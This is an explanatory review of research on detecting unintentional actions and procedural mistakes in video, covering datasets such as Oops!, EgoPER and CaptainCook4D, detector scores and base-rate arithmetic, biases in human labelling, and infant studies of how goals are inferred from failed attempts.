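Most of the models tested on UCF101-AD are small and open, and GPT-4o mini was old by June 2026. The leading closed models may do better. *VideoNet* (May 2026) compared how well models recognise specialised actions from a whole video and from only its middle frame. GPT models gained more from the rest of the video than existing open models, which gained little and so seem to rely mostly on objects and settings. A model that uses the movement is more likely to notice that the dunk is missing.

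Open models still had trouble judging outcomes in November 2026. In *S1Arena-MM*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 33 of them on a large set of decisions based on images, video and audio. The best model judged correctly whether a robot had succeeded at its task 63.6 per cent of the time, and many of the others were close to 50. No model exceeded 61 per cent on whether objects would touch or cars collide, where chance was 50. Letting models reason first didn't help with those physical questions, and none that did got above 58 per cent. Recognising what a video is about was evidently much easier, as the 33 models matched videos to their captions with an average accuracy of 96.2 per cent.

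The number of frames also mattered when the evidence was brief. In one task, models had to detect whether someone had inserted a short clip into a long video and, if so, where. A model that read one frame per second answered 94.2 per cent of the questions correctly. When Lin and colleagues limited the same model to 16 to 64 frames, it scored 60.2 to 84.6 per cent. A trip can last less than a second, so even a model that reads one frame per second may miss it.

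*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence on the strongest closed models. Its October 2026 benchmark has 522 questions about what people infer at a glance from images and short videos, including what somebody intends. One question is why a person stops running after a bus. The models write their own answers, which must meet every criterion set by the question's author.

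People scored 91.9 per cent on the video questions. The best of the 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra, scored 51.1 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 36.5 per cent. Social understanding, which includes questions about intentions, was the weakest area for 21 of the models. Missed visual cues were the most common cause of errors on questions about people's thoughts and intentions, accounting for 39 per cent. In another 23 per cent, the model misjudged the intention itself.

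These questions are not specifically about accidents, so the scores can't replace results on *Oops!* or *Black Swan*. They do suggest that reading intentions from video remained difficult for the best models in October 2026. GPT-6-astra improved by 17.9 points on the video questions when Guo and colleagues raised the number of frames from 10 to 500. Video-ChatGPT had gained almost nothing from extra frames in 2024, so a newer model may benefit much more from seeing the exact moment when an action goes wrong.

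## How are mistakes found when a person follows a procedure?

An error can be hard to see even when a recipe or an assembly task makes the goal clear. A cook who salts a soup twice moves smoothly and intends each movement, so a detector that looks for stumbles, as one trained on *Oops!* might, would miss the error. To recognise the second salting as a mistake, a program needs a standard to compare it with, such as a recipe, an assembly order or a record of correct runs.

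Lee, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection in Egocentric Procedural Task Videos*, contrast procedural errors with a person falling to the ground, which a viewer can recognise without knowing the task. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) gives the example of pouring water into a bowl, an ordinary action that is a mistake if the instructions call for a different bowl, the one that holds the oats.

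In *EgoOops*, Haneji, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) measured how much written instructions help a program find mistakes. In one video, somebody uses tape where the text calls for glue, and the taping looks fine unless it is compared with the text. They trained a classifier to label steps in craft, electronics and chemistry tasks as correct, a mistake or a correction. They scored it by average precision, which is high when a program ranks true cases above everything else. Given the correct start and end of each step, the classifier scored 34.7 out of 100 with the written instruction and 4.7 without it. When a program also had to find the steps, the scores fell to 2.5 with the instruction and 0.3 without it. The dataset has only 95 errors, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

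### What counts as an error

Most of these datasets use head-mounted cameras, which show the hands and what they are holding. For *Assembly101*, Sener, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) asked 53 adults to take apart and rebuild toy vehicles, guided only by a picture of the finished toy. Someone who attaches the cabin too early can't fit the interior and has to take the cabin off. The annotators label attaching it too early as a mistake and removing it as a correction. Mistakes make up 15.9 per cent of the assembly steps and corrections 6.7 per cent.

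For *HoloAssist*, Wang, Kwon and colleagues (2023) paired each performer with an instructor who watched the headset video live and gave spoken advice. The performers had only a rough description of the task. About 6 per cent of their small actions, such as pressing a button, were mistakes.

In the cooking datasets, the procedure is a recipe. Peddi, Arya and colleagues (2023), in *CaptainCook4D*, sort errors into preparation, measurement, technique, timing, temperature, missing steps and order. Lee and colleagues, in their dataset EgoPER, count any departure from a recipe's task graph as an error. A task graph is a diagram of the steps and the orders in which a cook may do them. EgoPER's error types are omission, addition, modification, slip and correction. Its "slip" is broader than Reason's because it covers any execution that misses the step's goal, including pouring water into the wrong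 bowl because the cook misunderstood the recipe.

| Dataset | Footage | Standard | Did people make errors on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly101, by Sener and colleagues | 362 assembly and disassembly sequences | A picture of the finished toy, and whether the parts fit | No |
| HoloAssist, by Wang and colleagues | 166 hours, 20 tasks | An instructor's knowledge of the task | No |
| CaptainCook4D, by Peddi and colleagues | 94.5 hours, 24 recipes | A recipe and its task graph | Often, but many errors were unplanned |
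| EgoPER, by Lee and colleagues | 28 hours, 5 recipes | A task graph | Yes, from scripts |
| EgoOops, by Haneji and colleagues | 6.8 hours, 5 tasks | Written instructions | In half the recordings |

*Mistake Attribution* notes that such datasets usually don't mark the point of no return, after which the person can't undo the error. Anyone who wanted to keep the good part of a recording would have to find that point separately.

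### Errors on instruction

Someone who drops a tortilla because the script says to has departed from the recipe, but did so on purpose, like the volunteers who staged falls.

Planned errors matter little to a program that only compares footage with a recipe, because stirring tea with a knife instead of a spoon departs from the recipe whether or not the performer planned it. They matter more to a program that looks for signs of a person getting something wrong, such as hesitating, searching or looking back at the instructions. A performer who knows which error is coming probably shows fewer of these signs, or acts them out.

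Peddi and colleagues offered participants three ways to produce errors: improvise them, follow a prepared script with missing and out-of-order steps, or write their own script. The participants weren't experienced cooks, and many of the errors in the improvised recordings were unplanned. In one recording of cucumber raita, the cook made three errors deliberately but also forgot to peel the cucumber. After improvising, participants listed the errors they had made. These lists are better evidence of intention than a stranger's guess, provided participants noticed their errors and reported which ones they had planned.

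In half of Haneji and colleagues' recordings, participants tried to avoid mistakes but still made careless ones. Those recordings are more useful for studying intention than the half with staged mistakes, but there are only 25 of them.

### Learning from correct runs

Nobody can list every mistake a person might make while cooking a dish, so several methods train only on correct runs and flag whatever departs from them. One of these, *PREGO* (Flaborea, D'Amely di Melendugno and colleagues, 2024), works on live video. One part of the program recognises the current step from the footage. A language model, given examples of correct sequences and the steps so far, predicts what the current step should be. If the two steps differ, PREGO reports a mistake.

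Suppose a recipe has five steps: get a bowl, add water, add milk, crack an egg and mix. The water, milk and egg can be added in any order. After the cook gets the bowl and adds the water, the language model might predict milk. If the cook cracks the egg instead, PREGO reports a mistake, although the cook has done nothing wrong. A better prediction wouldn't fix this, because there are two correct next steps and the method compares the footage with only one. Its successor, *TI-PREGO* (2024), adds step-by-step reasoning to the prediction but still describes reliable live detection of unfamiliar errors as an unsolved problem.

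Lee and colleagues use correct runs to check how a person carries out a step. Their program EgoPED divides a finished video into steps and compares each frame with several typical examples of the same step, because people pour and stir in more than one way. It also tracks which objects the hands are touching, which helps distinguish a knife from a spoon. EgoPED counts a frame as an error if it resembles none of the examples. *Modeling Multiple Normal Action Representations for Error Detection in Procedural Tasks* (2025) develops the same idea in a method called AMNAR.

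Comparing frames this way can catch errors nobody has seen before, but it also tends to flag correct techniques that are missing from the training videos.

### A graph of what must come first

A precedence graph handles the egg better because it records which steps must come before which others and leaves the remaining order open. *Task Graph Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Procedural Activity Understanding in Egocentric Videos* (Seminara, Farinella and Furnari, 2025) uses the five-step recipe above as its example. Water, milk and egg each depend on the bowl, and mixing depends on all three ingredients.

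If every permitted next step is equally likely, a correct run looks like this:

| Steps already done | Permitted next | Observed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bowl | Bowl | 1 |
| Bowl | Water, milk, egg | Milk | 1/3 |
| Bowl, milk | Water, egg | Water | 1/2 |
| Bowl, milk, water | Egg | Egg | 1 |
| Bowl, milk, water, egg | Mix | Mix | 1 |

The whole run has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 because it is one of six permitted orders. If the cook mixes after adding only the milk and water, the mixing step has a probability of zero, so the program can report a mistake and name the missing egg.

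To learn the graph from recordings, Seminara and colleagues replace these yes-or-no dependencies with weights. If Z(i, j) is how strongly step i depends on step j, the probability that step i comes next is

P(i) = Σ Z(i, j) / Σ Σ Z(h, j),

where j runs over the steps already done and h over all the steps still to do. Suppose that mixing has a weight of 1/3 on each ingredient, and that each ingredient has a weight of 1 on the bowl. After the bowl, milk and water, mixing scores 2/3 and the egg scores 1. Mixing therefore has a probability of (2/3)/(5/3), or 0.4, and the egg 0.6. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded orders more probable, and a final stage turns the weights into a graph.

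The precedence graph would not reveal that a cook has salted the soup twice, because every step that must come before the salt has still happened. Seminara and colleagues assume sequences without repeated steps. To catch the error, a program would also need to count how many times the cook adds salt. The graph also doesn't show whether the milk went into the bowl or onto the table, unless the program that recognises the steps can tell the difference.

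A learned task graph can also include a habitual order of steps as a required one. If every cook in the training videos adds water before milk, the graph may require that order even if either order would work. Performers in EgoPER and CaptainCook4D followed step orders drawn from the true task graphs, which gives the learning method unusually good evidence. Seminara and colleagues warn that real recordings may not represent the graph as faithfully.

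*PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built a related kind of diagram from correct runs but had few examples to work from. CaptainCook4D, for instance, has an average of only 3.9 error-free training runs per recipe. Across the paper's datasets, the diagrams allowed between 1.01 and 1.18 next steps on average. This is close to a single fixed order, so a cook with an unusual but harmless routine would look suspicious.

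The program PROVIA also handles what happens after an error. If a cook mixes before adding the egg, PROVIA records the mixing but doesn't count it as progress, so adding the egg and mixing again can still make sense. Methods such as PREGO include the early mixing in the history they use to predict the next step.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Execution errors are mistakes within a step, such as using the wrong tool. The table gives error detection accuracy for whole steps and, for EgoPER, an F1 score that reflects both missed errors and false alarms. For the F1 score, a detection counts as correct only if it overlaps the labelled error by at least half.

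| Method | EgoPER accuracy | EgoPER F1 | CaptainCook4D accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoPED, 2024 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 69.8 |
| AMNAR, 2025 | 64.4 | 29.4 | 72.3 |
| GTG2Vid, 2025 | 79.7 | 33.0 | – |
| AEM, 2026 | 66.7 | 39.0 | 71.9 |
| ZeProM, June 2026 | 84.1 | 41.0 | 69.0 |

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* introduces ZeProM, a zero-shot method that gives a general video-language model the list of steps and prompts it to divide the video, match each part to a step and explain any error. Combining the model's original answer with five more raised accuracy on EgoPER to 86.7. But the method still misses, misplaces or invents many errors, with an F1 score of 41.0 on EgoPER and only 17.9 on CaptainCook4D.

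Omissions require a separate test because a missing step has no footage to examine. On EgoPER, GTG2Vid had the highest omission accuracy at 75.1, followed by ZeProM at 72.1 and EgoPED at 65.1. AMNAR's CaptainCook4D score excludes both missing steps and ordering errors, so it doesn't show whether the method can detect either.

Methods that detect mistakes in the order of steps as they happen are usually tested on Assembly101-O and Epic-tent-O, which Flaborea and colleagues adapted from videos of people assembling toys and putting up a tent. On a scale from 0 to 1, PREGO's F1 scores on these tests in 2024 were 0.33 and 0.29, and an early version of Seminara and colleagues' graph method scored 0.54 and 0.47.

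Wen and colleagues found that a program could score a perfect 1.000 on both tests without looking at the video, by reporting two steps at fixed times. This works because each test recording with a mistake ends at its first mistake, and the scoring treats the last step reported as the mistake. The earlier scores therefore don't measure how well a method detects errors in the order of steps. The tests also leave out everything after the first mistake, where 73 per cent of the mistakes in the full Assembly101 annotations occur.

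Wen and colleagues instead used complete recordings that included both order and execution errors, and set each method's threshold to allow about one false alarm per ten minutes of correct work. PROVIA caught 15.4 per cent of the mistakes in CaptainCook4D and 3.4 per cent in HoloAssist. The best controls that ignored the video caught 10.2 and 1.8 per cent, respectively. On IndustReal, a small toy-assembly dataset, no method beat all the controls.

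These results look much worse than ZeProM's, but the tasks differ. ZeProM uses the finished video and the written steps, while PROVIA uses only past frames, learns the procedure from a few recordings, and has a far smaller model. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, from November 2026, combines live detection with written instructions, so its results should better indicate what a kitchen assistant could do.

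### Departures that aren't mistakes

Lee and colleagues count sweetening tea with sugar instead of honey as a modification, and therefore an error, though they acknowledge that a modification needn't change the outcome of the step. The cook may have misread the recipe, run out of honey or preferred sugar. A reward learner should ignore the sugar if the cook misread the recipe, but include it in what it learns if the cook prefers sugar. EgoPER and CaptainCook4D don't label preferences or improvisation, and a performer following an error script doesn't reveal them.

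Corrections cause a more immediate problem. Lee and colleagues count them as errors, and Flaborea and colleagues count them as procedural mistakes in the tent videos, so a filter that discarded every "error" would discard corrections too. But a correction is deliberate and can be excellent evidence of a goal. For example, someone who removes a toy's cabin to fit the interior has shown that they want the interior in place.

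The ZeProM paper questions whether corrections should count as mistakes. In one EgoPER video, a person pours water into a cup and then from the cup into the bowl. The annotators marked both pours as mistakes, while ZeProM treated them as one successful way to get water into the bowl. Labeling choices like this may partly explain why ZeProM's average F1 score was lower on corrections (31.8) than on the other types of execution error (42.7 to 47.9).

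HoloAssist is better suited to separating these cases because its annotators distinguished mistakes that performers corrected themselves, mistakes that instructors corrected aloud, and mistakes that nobody corrected. A self-correction suggests that the performer didn't want the result, while an instructor's correction shows only that somebody else objected. Wang and colleagues merged all three types into one class for their benchmark and left the differences for later study.

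An instructor's silence is also ambiguous. Instructors interrupted critical mistakes within five seconds, but often let performers deal with dropped screws and wrenches themselves. A program that treated silence as approval would misclassify these drops as correct actions.

Gaze may help, though the evidence so far is only about finding mistakes, not explaining them. *Gazing Into Missteps* (2024) predicts where a person will look and flags a mistake when they look elsewhere. It ranked first in the HoloAssist mistake-detection challenge. In an early test by Wang and colleagues, adding gaze to images and hand positions raised the share of mistakes found from 11.5 to 50.0 per cent, but lowered the overall F-score from 36.2 to 32.1. They used only a tenth of the data, so neither change is very reliable.

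When a recipe calls for honey, a cook who searches for it before taking the sugar is probably improvising, while one who reaches straight for the sugar may prefer it or may have misread the recipe. If an instructor then points out the honey, a cook who switches to it probably made a mistake, and one who keeps using sugar probably prefers it. HoloAssist's transcripts link spoken corrections to the actions they concern, so researchers could look for such responses without recording new videos.

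## How reliable are the detectors, and where do they fail?

The scores so far come from clips that nearly all contain an accident. Filtering unintended actions out of ordinary video requires a detector that doesn't also flag intended ones, and a high score on *Oops!* doesn't show that a detector meets this requirement. A program can earn part of that score without using the footage of the accident.

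### How far a blind guess gets

Always guessing the midpoint of the video comes within one second of the moment an annotator marked as the failure in 53.1 per cent of the test clips, and within a quarter of a second in 21.0 per cent. Epstein and colleagues, who ran this control, report 25.9 and 6.8 per cent for random guessing. The midpoint does well partly because they had excluded clips in which the failure came right at the start or end. Xu and colleagues, who studied disagreement among annotators, report that 40 per cent of the accidents begin in the middle part of the clip.

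Some programs that use the footage score lower than the midpoint guess, which located 53.1 per cent of onsets within one second. A network trained only on the labels, with no pretraining on a puzzle or any other task, located 47.8 per cent, and a program that measured only the amount of motion located 50.7 per cent. The fine-tuned Kinetics network located 75.9 per cent, so it clearly used information from the video. Measured from the midpoint guess, which is a better baseline than zero, it covered about two-thirds of the distance to the fourth human worker's 88.0 per cent.

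A program can also take a shortcut in classification by telling early windows from late ones, because in these clips the intended behaviour comes before the accident. Suppose it labels every window in the first half of a clip intentional and every window in the second half unintentional. In the kitchen clip, where the woman trips at second 6 of 10, it gets 31 of the 37 windows right, or 84 per cent. It would do less well on most clips. In a clip of the median length, it would average about 65 per cent if the onset were equally likely to fall anywhere, and perhaps 70 per cent given that onsets cluster towards the middle, compared with 64.0 per cent for the best detector of 2019.

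A network that sees one second at a time doesn't receive the position of that second, so it would have to guess from the picture. Someone upright on a skateboard probably comes early in the clip, and someone lying next to one probably comes late. Zatsarynna and colleagues came close to testing this shortcut when they trained their network only to predict which of two clips came first:

| What the network trained on | Classification | Onset within 1 s | Onset within 0.25 s |
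|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast between near and distant clips | 52.3 | 65.7 | 37.1 |
| Order, with clips from anywhere in the video | 60.0 | 66.2 | 36.0 |
| Order, with clips from one short stretch | 57.4 | 66.6 | 36.9 |
| Contrast and order together | 60.9 | 70.5 | 41.3 |
| None (midpoint guess) | – | 53.1 | 21.0 |

A network trained only on temporal order scores almost as high on classification as the full method. It can learn order without learning anything about intention, because it only has to learn that people in these videos start on their feet and end on the ground.

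The network must do more than tell early from late, though. A program that knew only each window's position could do no better at localization than make the same guess for every clip, and the features learned from order beat the midpoint guess by 13 points at the loose tolerance and 15 at the tight one. They did so even when both clips came from one short stretch of video, where early and late differ much less.

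Xu and colleagues tried to stop detectors from guessing the onset from the type of activity, but such guessing could explain only part of the detectors' accuracy. If skateboarding accidents are spread evenly over their usual range of 1.6 to 4.2 seconds, a program that always guessed 2.9 seconds for skateboarding would be within one second of the onset 77 per cent of the time, but within a quarter of a second only 19 per cent of the time. Guessing could therefore explain much of a score at the one-second tolerance, but not the 36 to 55 per cent that detectors reach at a quarter of a second. To score that high, they must be responding to something visible around the onset.

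### Errors on each kind of clip

Finding the most accident-like moment in a clip is easier than deciding whether there was an accident. The nearest thing to a test of the second ability is the confusion matrix that Epstein and colleagues published for two of their networks. It gives the share of each kind of clip that received each label:

| Network and true label | Labelled intentional | Labelled transitional | Labelled unintentional |
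|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics, fine-tuned: intentional | 62.2 | 10.2 | 27.6 |
| Kinetics, fine-tuned: transitional | 22.9 | 43.9 | 33.2 |
| Kinetics, fine-tuned: unintentional | 23.3 | 9.3 | 67.4 |
| Speed, frozen: intentional | 43.0 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| Speed, frozen: transitional | 24.8 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| Speed, frozen: unintentional | 21.5 | 16.0 | 62.5 |

A filter that keeps only the clips the Kinetics network labels intentional wrongly removes 37.8 per cent of the intentional clips and lets 23.3 per cent of the unintentional ones through. With the speed network, the filter lets through about as many unintentional clips but wrongly removes 57 per cent of the intentional ones. The two networks are only 11 points apart in overall accuracy, and for someone building a filter, nearly all of the difference that matters is in how many intentional clips it wrongly removes.

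These figures are from 2019, and newer detectors perform better. They also come from footage of the moments before accidents, when people are often on ladders, skateboards or ice. A detector might raise fewer false alarms on someone washing dishes, because the scene looks less risky, or more, because it wasn't trained on that activity.

### When one clip in fifty is an accident

In the *Oops!* sample that Duka and colleagues used, 57 per cent of the one-second clips are transitional or unintentional. Ordinary footage contains far fewer accidents, and this changes what a flag means. Let r be the share of clips that show an accident, h the share of accidents that the detector flags, and f the share of intended clips that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged clips that really are accidents is

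r h / [r h + (1 − r) f].

Suppose that 2 per cent of clips show an accident (r), a figure that is assumed, not measured. The Kinetics network flags 76.7 per cent of accidents (h) and 37.8 per cent of clips in which nothing goes wrong (f). In 10,000 clips, it would flag 153 of the 200 accidents and 3,704 of the 9,800 other clips.

The next table compares this with two hypothetical detectors. The first is right 82.6 per cent of the time on both kinds of clip, which is the best classification score of 2022, assuming the same error rate for each kind. The second is right 95 per cent of the time on both.

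| Per 10,000 clips, 200 of them accidents | 2019 network | 82.6% right | 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents flagged | 153 | 165 | 190 |
| Intended clips flagged | 3,704 | 1,705 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are real accidents | 4% | 9% | 28% |
| Share of all clips discarded | 39% | 19% | 7% |
| Accidents among the clips that remain | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The 2019 network would cut contamination from 2 per cent to about 0.8 per cent, but it would also discard 39 per cent of the data. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how plentiful the footage is and how much damage each accident left in the data does. Detectors tend to react to large visual changes, so the clips discarded by mistake would probably include a lot of jumping, throwing and diving, and a robot would learn from footage in which people are less active than in real life.

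Even the 95 per cent detector is wrong about nearly three-quarters of the clips it flags. This hardly matters if the flagged clips, 7 per cent of a large collection, are thrown away, but it is a serious problem if they are used as negative examples, because most of them would show people doing what they meant to do. If accidents made up 0.2 per cent of the clips instead of 2, fewer than 4 per cent of the flagged clips would show accidents.

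The same arithmetic applies to a detector's confidence scores. Suppose a detector trained on the *Oops!* mix, where the odds of an accident are about 1.3 to 1, gives a clip an 80 per cent chance of being an accident, or odds of 4 to 1. The footage has therefore multiplied the odds by about 3. In a collection where the odds start at 1 to 49, the same footage raises the chance of an accident to only about 6 per cent. A builder who relied on the 80 per cent figure and gave the clip a weight of 0.2 would discount it by 80 per cent, even though it probably shows no accident.

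The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of the video. If a detector raises false alarms on 5 per cent of one-second clips, and the errors are independent, a ten-second video in which nothing goes wrong has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. For the 2019 network, the same calculation gives 99 per cent. Real errors come in runs, so the true figures would be lower.

More recent error rates come from related tasks, such as UCF101-AD's actions that never happen and the cooking tests by Wen and colleagues, so they can't be added directly to the table. Wen and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate and then count the mistakes caught. This is more useful than an accuracy score because it shows what a detector can find at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

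### The accidents that detectors miss

Epstein and colleagues sorted 270 videos into nine types by the cause of the accident and measured how their networks did on each. The networks did worst when the surroundings caused the accident, as when someone slips on ice, and when something intervened without warning, such as a bird swooping in. They also did comparatively badly when the person in the video couldn't see what was coming, and when the person didn't know something, such as that fire is hot. They did better on accidents involving several people, probably because a collision between two people is easy to see. Each type had only 30 videos on average, so modest differences between types could be due to chance.

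Limited knowledge is the cause that should most worry anyone building a reward learner. Someone who picks up a hot pan without knowing it is hot makes a mistake in Reason's sense, but moves smoothly until they let go. The trouble with sudden interventions is more surprising, because an event like a bird swooping in is easy to see. Perhaps the training videos contained too few such events, or the networks relied on signs of a body losing its balance, which appeared too late.

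The detector by Duka and colleagues did very well on a clip of a zip-line ride that stops abruptly and turns the rider upside down. Among its worst results were a clip showing the aftermath of an all-terrain vehicle hitting the back of a car, and a clip of someone who falls into a lake while trying to throw a bucket of water over somebody else. The lake clip contains a deliberate throw, a splash and a fall close together, and the labels before and after the fall depend on whose plan the viewer is following.

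Detectors can also pick the wrong part of an accident. In Xu and colleagues' work on annotator disagreement, the fine-tuned Kinetics network located the fall in a video of someone crossing a single-plank bridge, but not the slip that caused it. A builder who cut the video at the fall would keep the slip. In another video, their detector trained on spliced successes mistook a child's deliberate run under a quilt for the accident and missed the child's fall. They suggest that the model had rarely seen anyone run under a quilt. That explanation is reasonable but worrying, because people deliberately do many things that rarely appear in training sets.

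### Tests beyond *Oops!*

Zatsarynna and colleagues also tested their features on LAD2000, a collection of anomalous videos, and report that these outperformed earlier self-supervised methods there too. This shows that the features are useful outside fail compilations, but not that they track intention, because anomalies include deliberate acts as well as accidents. Xu and colleagues, for example, give fighting and stealing as typical anomalies. Zatsarynna and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how such methods perform on a wider range of unintentional actions.

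Both 2022 methods by Xu and colleagues also did well on THUMOS14, a standard test of finding when an action starts and ends in a long video. For that test, they retrained the networks on THUMOS14's own labels. The results show that the designs work for more than one problem, but they don't measure how often an accident detector would raise false alarms on ordinary video.

Xu and colleagues gathered 3,004 videos of successful actions from YouTube but used them only for training. Anyone could measure a detector's false-alarm rate by setting a few hundred of these aside, training on the rest, and counting how many of the held-out videos it flags. A high rate would show that the detector is reacting to the activity rather than to failure. Because the activities would match those in the fail videos, this would be a harder and more informative test than footage of people washing up.

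### How good are the human labels?

All these error rates are measured against human judgement. People seem to share an idea of what "intentional" means. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* describes a 1997 study by Malle and Knobe in which people tended to judge the same behaviours alike, whether or not they had been given a definition. But people who agree can all be wrong, especially when they watch the same footage at the same speed and know how it ends.

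Playback speed can change how deliberate an act looks. *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a real murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in professional American football. People who watched in slow motion saw more intent than people who watched at normal speed, and felt that the person had had more time to act. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, this happened even when viewers knew how much time had really passed, so telling annotators the true speed might not help.

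Later studies of football referees give mixed support. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees chose more severe punishments after slow-motion clips, most clearly for high-impact tackles, but it didn't measure perceived intent directly. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* (Mather and Breivik, 2020) did measure it, by showing 80 elite English officials 60 incidents from foreign leagues at normal speed, quarter speed or a mixture of the two. The officials judged 53.8 per cent of incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56.3 per cent at normal speed, a difference small enough to be chance. Slow motion made red-card incidents look worse and yellow-card incidents look milder.

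The comparison is imperfect because every clip lasted six seconds, so the quarter-speed version covered only a second and a half of play, and officials who saw it missed most of the build-up. Even so, 60 incidents are much better evidence than the 2016 football experiment, which, as Mather and Breivik point out, used only one tackle. The safest reading is that slow motion can mislead some viewers about some incidents, and that experts may resist it. The *Oops!* annotators are closer to the viewers of that tackle than to the referees, because both the annotators and those viewers were Mechanical Turk workers without special training. If a fail compilation slows down a fall, the labels for that fall deserve some suspicion. Asking one group of workers to mark clips at full speed and another to mark the same clips at half speed would show how much the speed changes the labels.

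Camera position also affects how intentional an act looks. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* reports an experiment in which 250 people watched real police incidents. Those who saw body camera footage rated the officers' acts as less intentional (5.10 on average) than those who saw dashboard camera footage (5.61), a modest gap of 0.43 standard deviations. Cooking and assembly datasets mostly use head-mounted cameras, while friends and bystanders film most fails from a distance, so the same fumble might look more accidental in one kind of dataset than in the other.

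Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened, may also distort the labels. Xu and colleagues show a video of a man whose push-ups end in a fall. One annotator marked the onset of the failure when he got up off the ground, another when he pushed down, and a third when he fell. An annotator who knows that the man will fall may see the fall beginning in a good push-up and mark the onset too early.

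In one of the body-camera experiments, with 260 people, some incidents ended badly and others neutrally. Average ratings of intent differed between the two outcomes by only 0.11 for body-camera footage and 0.13 for dashboard footage, in opposite directions. This is a little reassuring, but *Oops!* annotators judge when an action stopped going to plan, and hindsight has more room to affect that judgement than a rating of intent.

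### A test for evidence of intent

A detector should pass a test on video that wasn't selected for its accidents before a builder treats its flags as evidence that an action was unintentional. The people in the video should provide the labels by saying, soon afterwards, what they had been trying to do and when it stopped working. Two groups of strangers could label the same clips, one after watching to the end and the other after stopping at a random point. The difference between the groups would measure the effect of hindsight, and the difference between the strangers' labels and the participants' would show how far onlookers' judgments can be trusted.

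Testers should trim clips so that an accident can begin at any point in the clip or just after it ends. They should also run controls that use only the elapsed time or only the amount of motion, and judge a detector by how much it improves on those controls.

The results should give misses and false alarms separately. If 2 per cent of clips show accidents, a detector that catches 95 per cent of them needs a false-alarm rate below about 1.9 per cent for its flags to be right more often than wrong. Showing that the rate is this low takes a fair amount of footage. For example, no false alarms on 300 independent clips of intended actions would give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent. Misses should be broken down by cause, since a detector could have a good average detection rate and still miss every accident caused by limited knowledge. About 140 accidents of each cause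 would be enough to measure a detection rate of 90 per cent to within five percentage points either way. These could come from fail videos, provided that the testers keep in mind that people chose those accidents for entertainment and they may not be typical.

The final part of the test should be pairs of clips that look alike but differ in what the person intended. For example, a goalkeeper dives for the ball, and a defender trips and lands in the same position. One man lies down on a pavement to look under his car, and another collapses beside his. An actor drops a tray on cue, and a waiter drops one by accident. The clips would have to show enough context, such as the ball, the car or the film crew, for a careful viewer to tell the two apart. A detector that responds only to loss of control would score both clips in a pair about the same, however well it did on *Oops!*.

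## Can the intended goal be recovered from a failed attempt?

Even a detector that found every accident would not identify what the person had been trying to do. Psychologists have studied whether children too young to answer questions can infer the goal of a failed attempt. Their experiments suggest that a failed attempt can contain enough information to identify its goal, but also that it is hard to prove that a child has inferred an intention.

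### Children who saw only failures

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five toys built for the experiment, so that no child had seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard, and another was a loop that could hang on a prong. Ten children watched an adult complete each act three times. Another ten watched him try and fail three times. His hand slipped off the dumbbell, for example, or he dropped the loop to the left of the prong, then to the right, then below it. He gave no sign of failure in words or expression. Each child then had 20 seconds with the toy.

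The children who had seen only failures performed the intended act in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 76 per cent for those who had seen it done. The rate was 24 per cent among children who saw no demonstration and 20 per cent among those who saw the adult handle the toys without a goal. Nine of the ten children in this last group copied at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Children of this age could therefore have copied the failures, but those who saw them mostly performed the intended act, which they had not been shown.

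In a second experiment with 60 children, half saw a person's hands slip off the dumbbell and half saw mechanical pincers make the same movements. Afterwards, 60 per cent of the children who saw the person pulled the dumbbell apart, but only 10 per cent of those who saw the pincers did. Meltzoff concluded that children interpret the behaviour of people, but not of machines, in terms of goals. The pincers may also have discouraged children from pulling, although none of the children fussed. In the first experiment, two of the ten children who saw no demonstration pulled the dumbbell apart, as did four of the ten who saw the adult only handle it, and both rates are higher than 10 per cent.

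Meltzoff cautioned that the children may have seen that the act had a goal without attributing an intention to the adult's mind. That simpler ability would be enough for a machine that only needs to identify the goal.

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, proposed that the toys themselves could explain the result. A loop held near a prong suggests hanging one on the other, whatever the adult wants. They repeated the experiment with two new conditions. In one, a screen hid the adult's actions, and the children saw only how the toy looked before and after. In the other, the adult held the parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and put them back. The table gives the percentage of trials in which children performed the intended act, with ten children in each group:

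| What the children saw | 19 months, within 20 s | 19 months, first action | 17 months, within 20 s | 17 months, first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76 | 60 | 70 | 62 |
| Failed attempts | 54 | 32 | 44 | 24 |
| Only the start and end states | 48 | 26 | 39 | 16 |
| The parts held close together | – | – | 48 | 28 |
| The toy handled without trying | 25 | 12 | – | – |

Failed attempts were not reliably more informative than either new condition. Children who saw the failed attempts usually did something else first, which suggests that they worked out the act partly by exploring the toy. Meltzoff had searched his recordings for this kind of trial and error and found none.

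These results weaken Meltzoff's interpretation but do not refute it. Groups of ten are too small to show that two conditions have the same effect. Holding a loop in front of a prong for ten seconds also strongly hints at its purpose, so children who responded to it may have been inferring an intention. And the toy-based explanation does not easily explain the results with the pincers, which slipped off the dumbbell just as the hands did.

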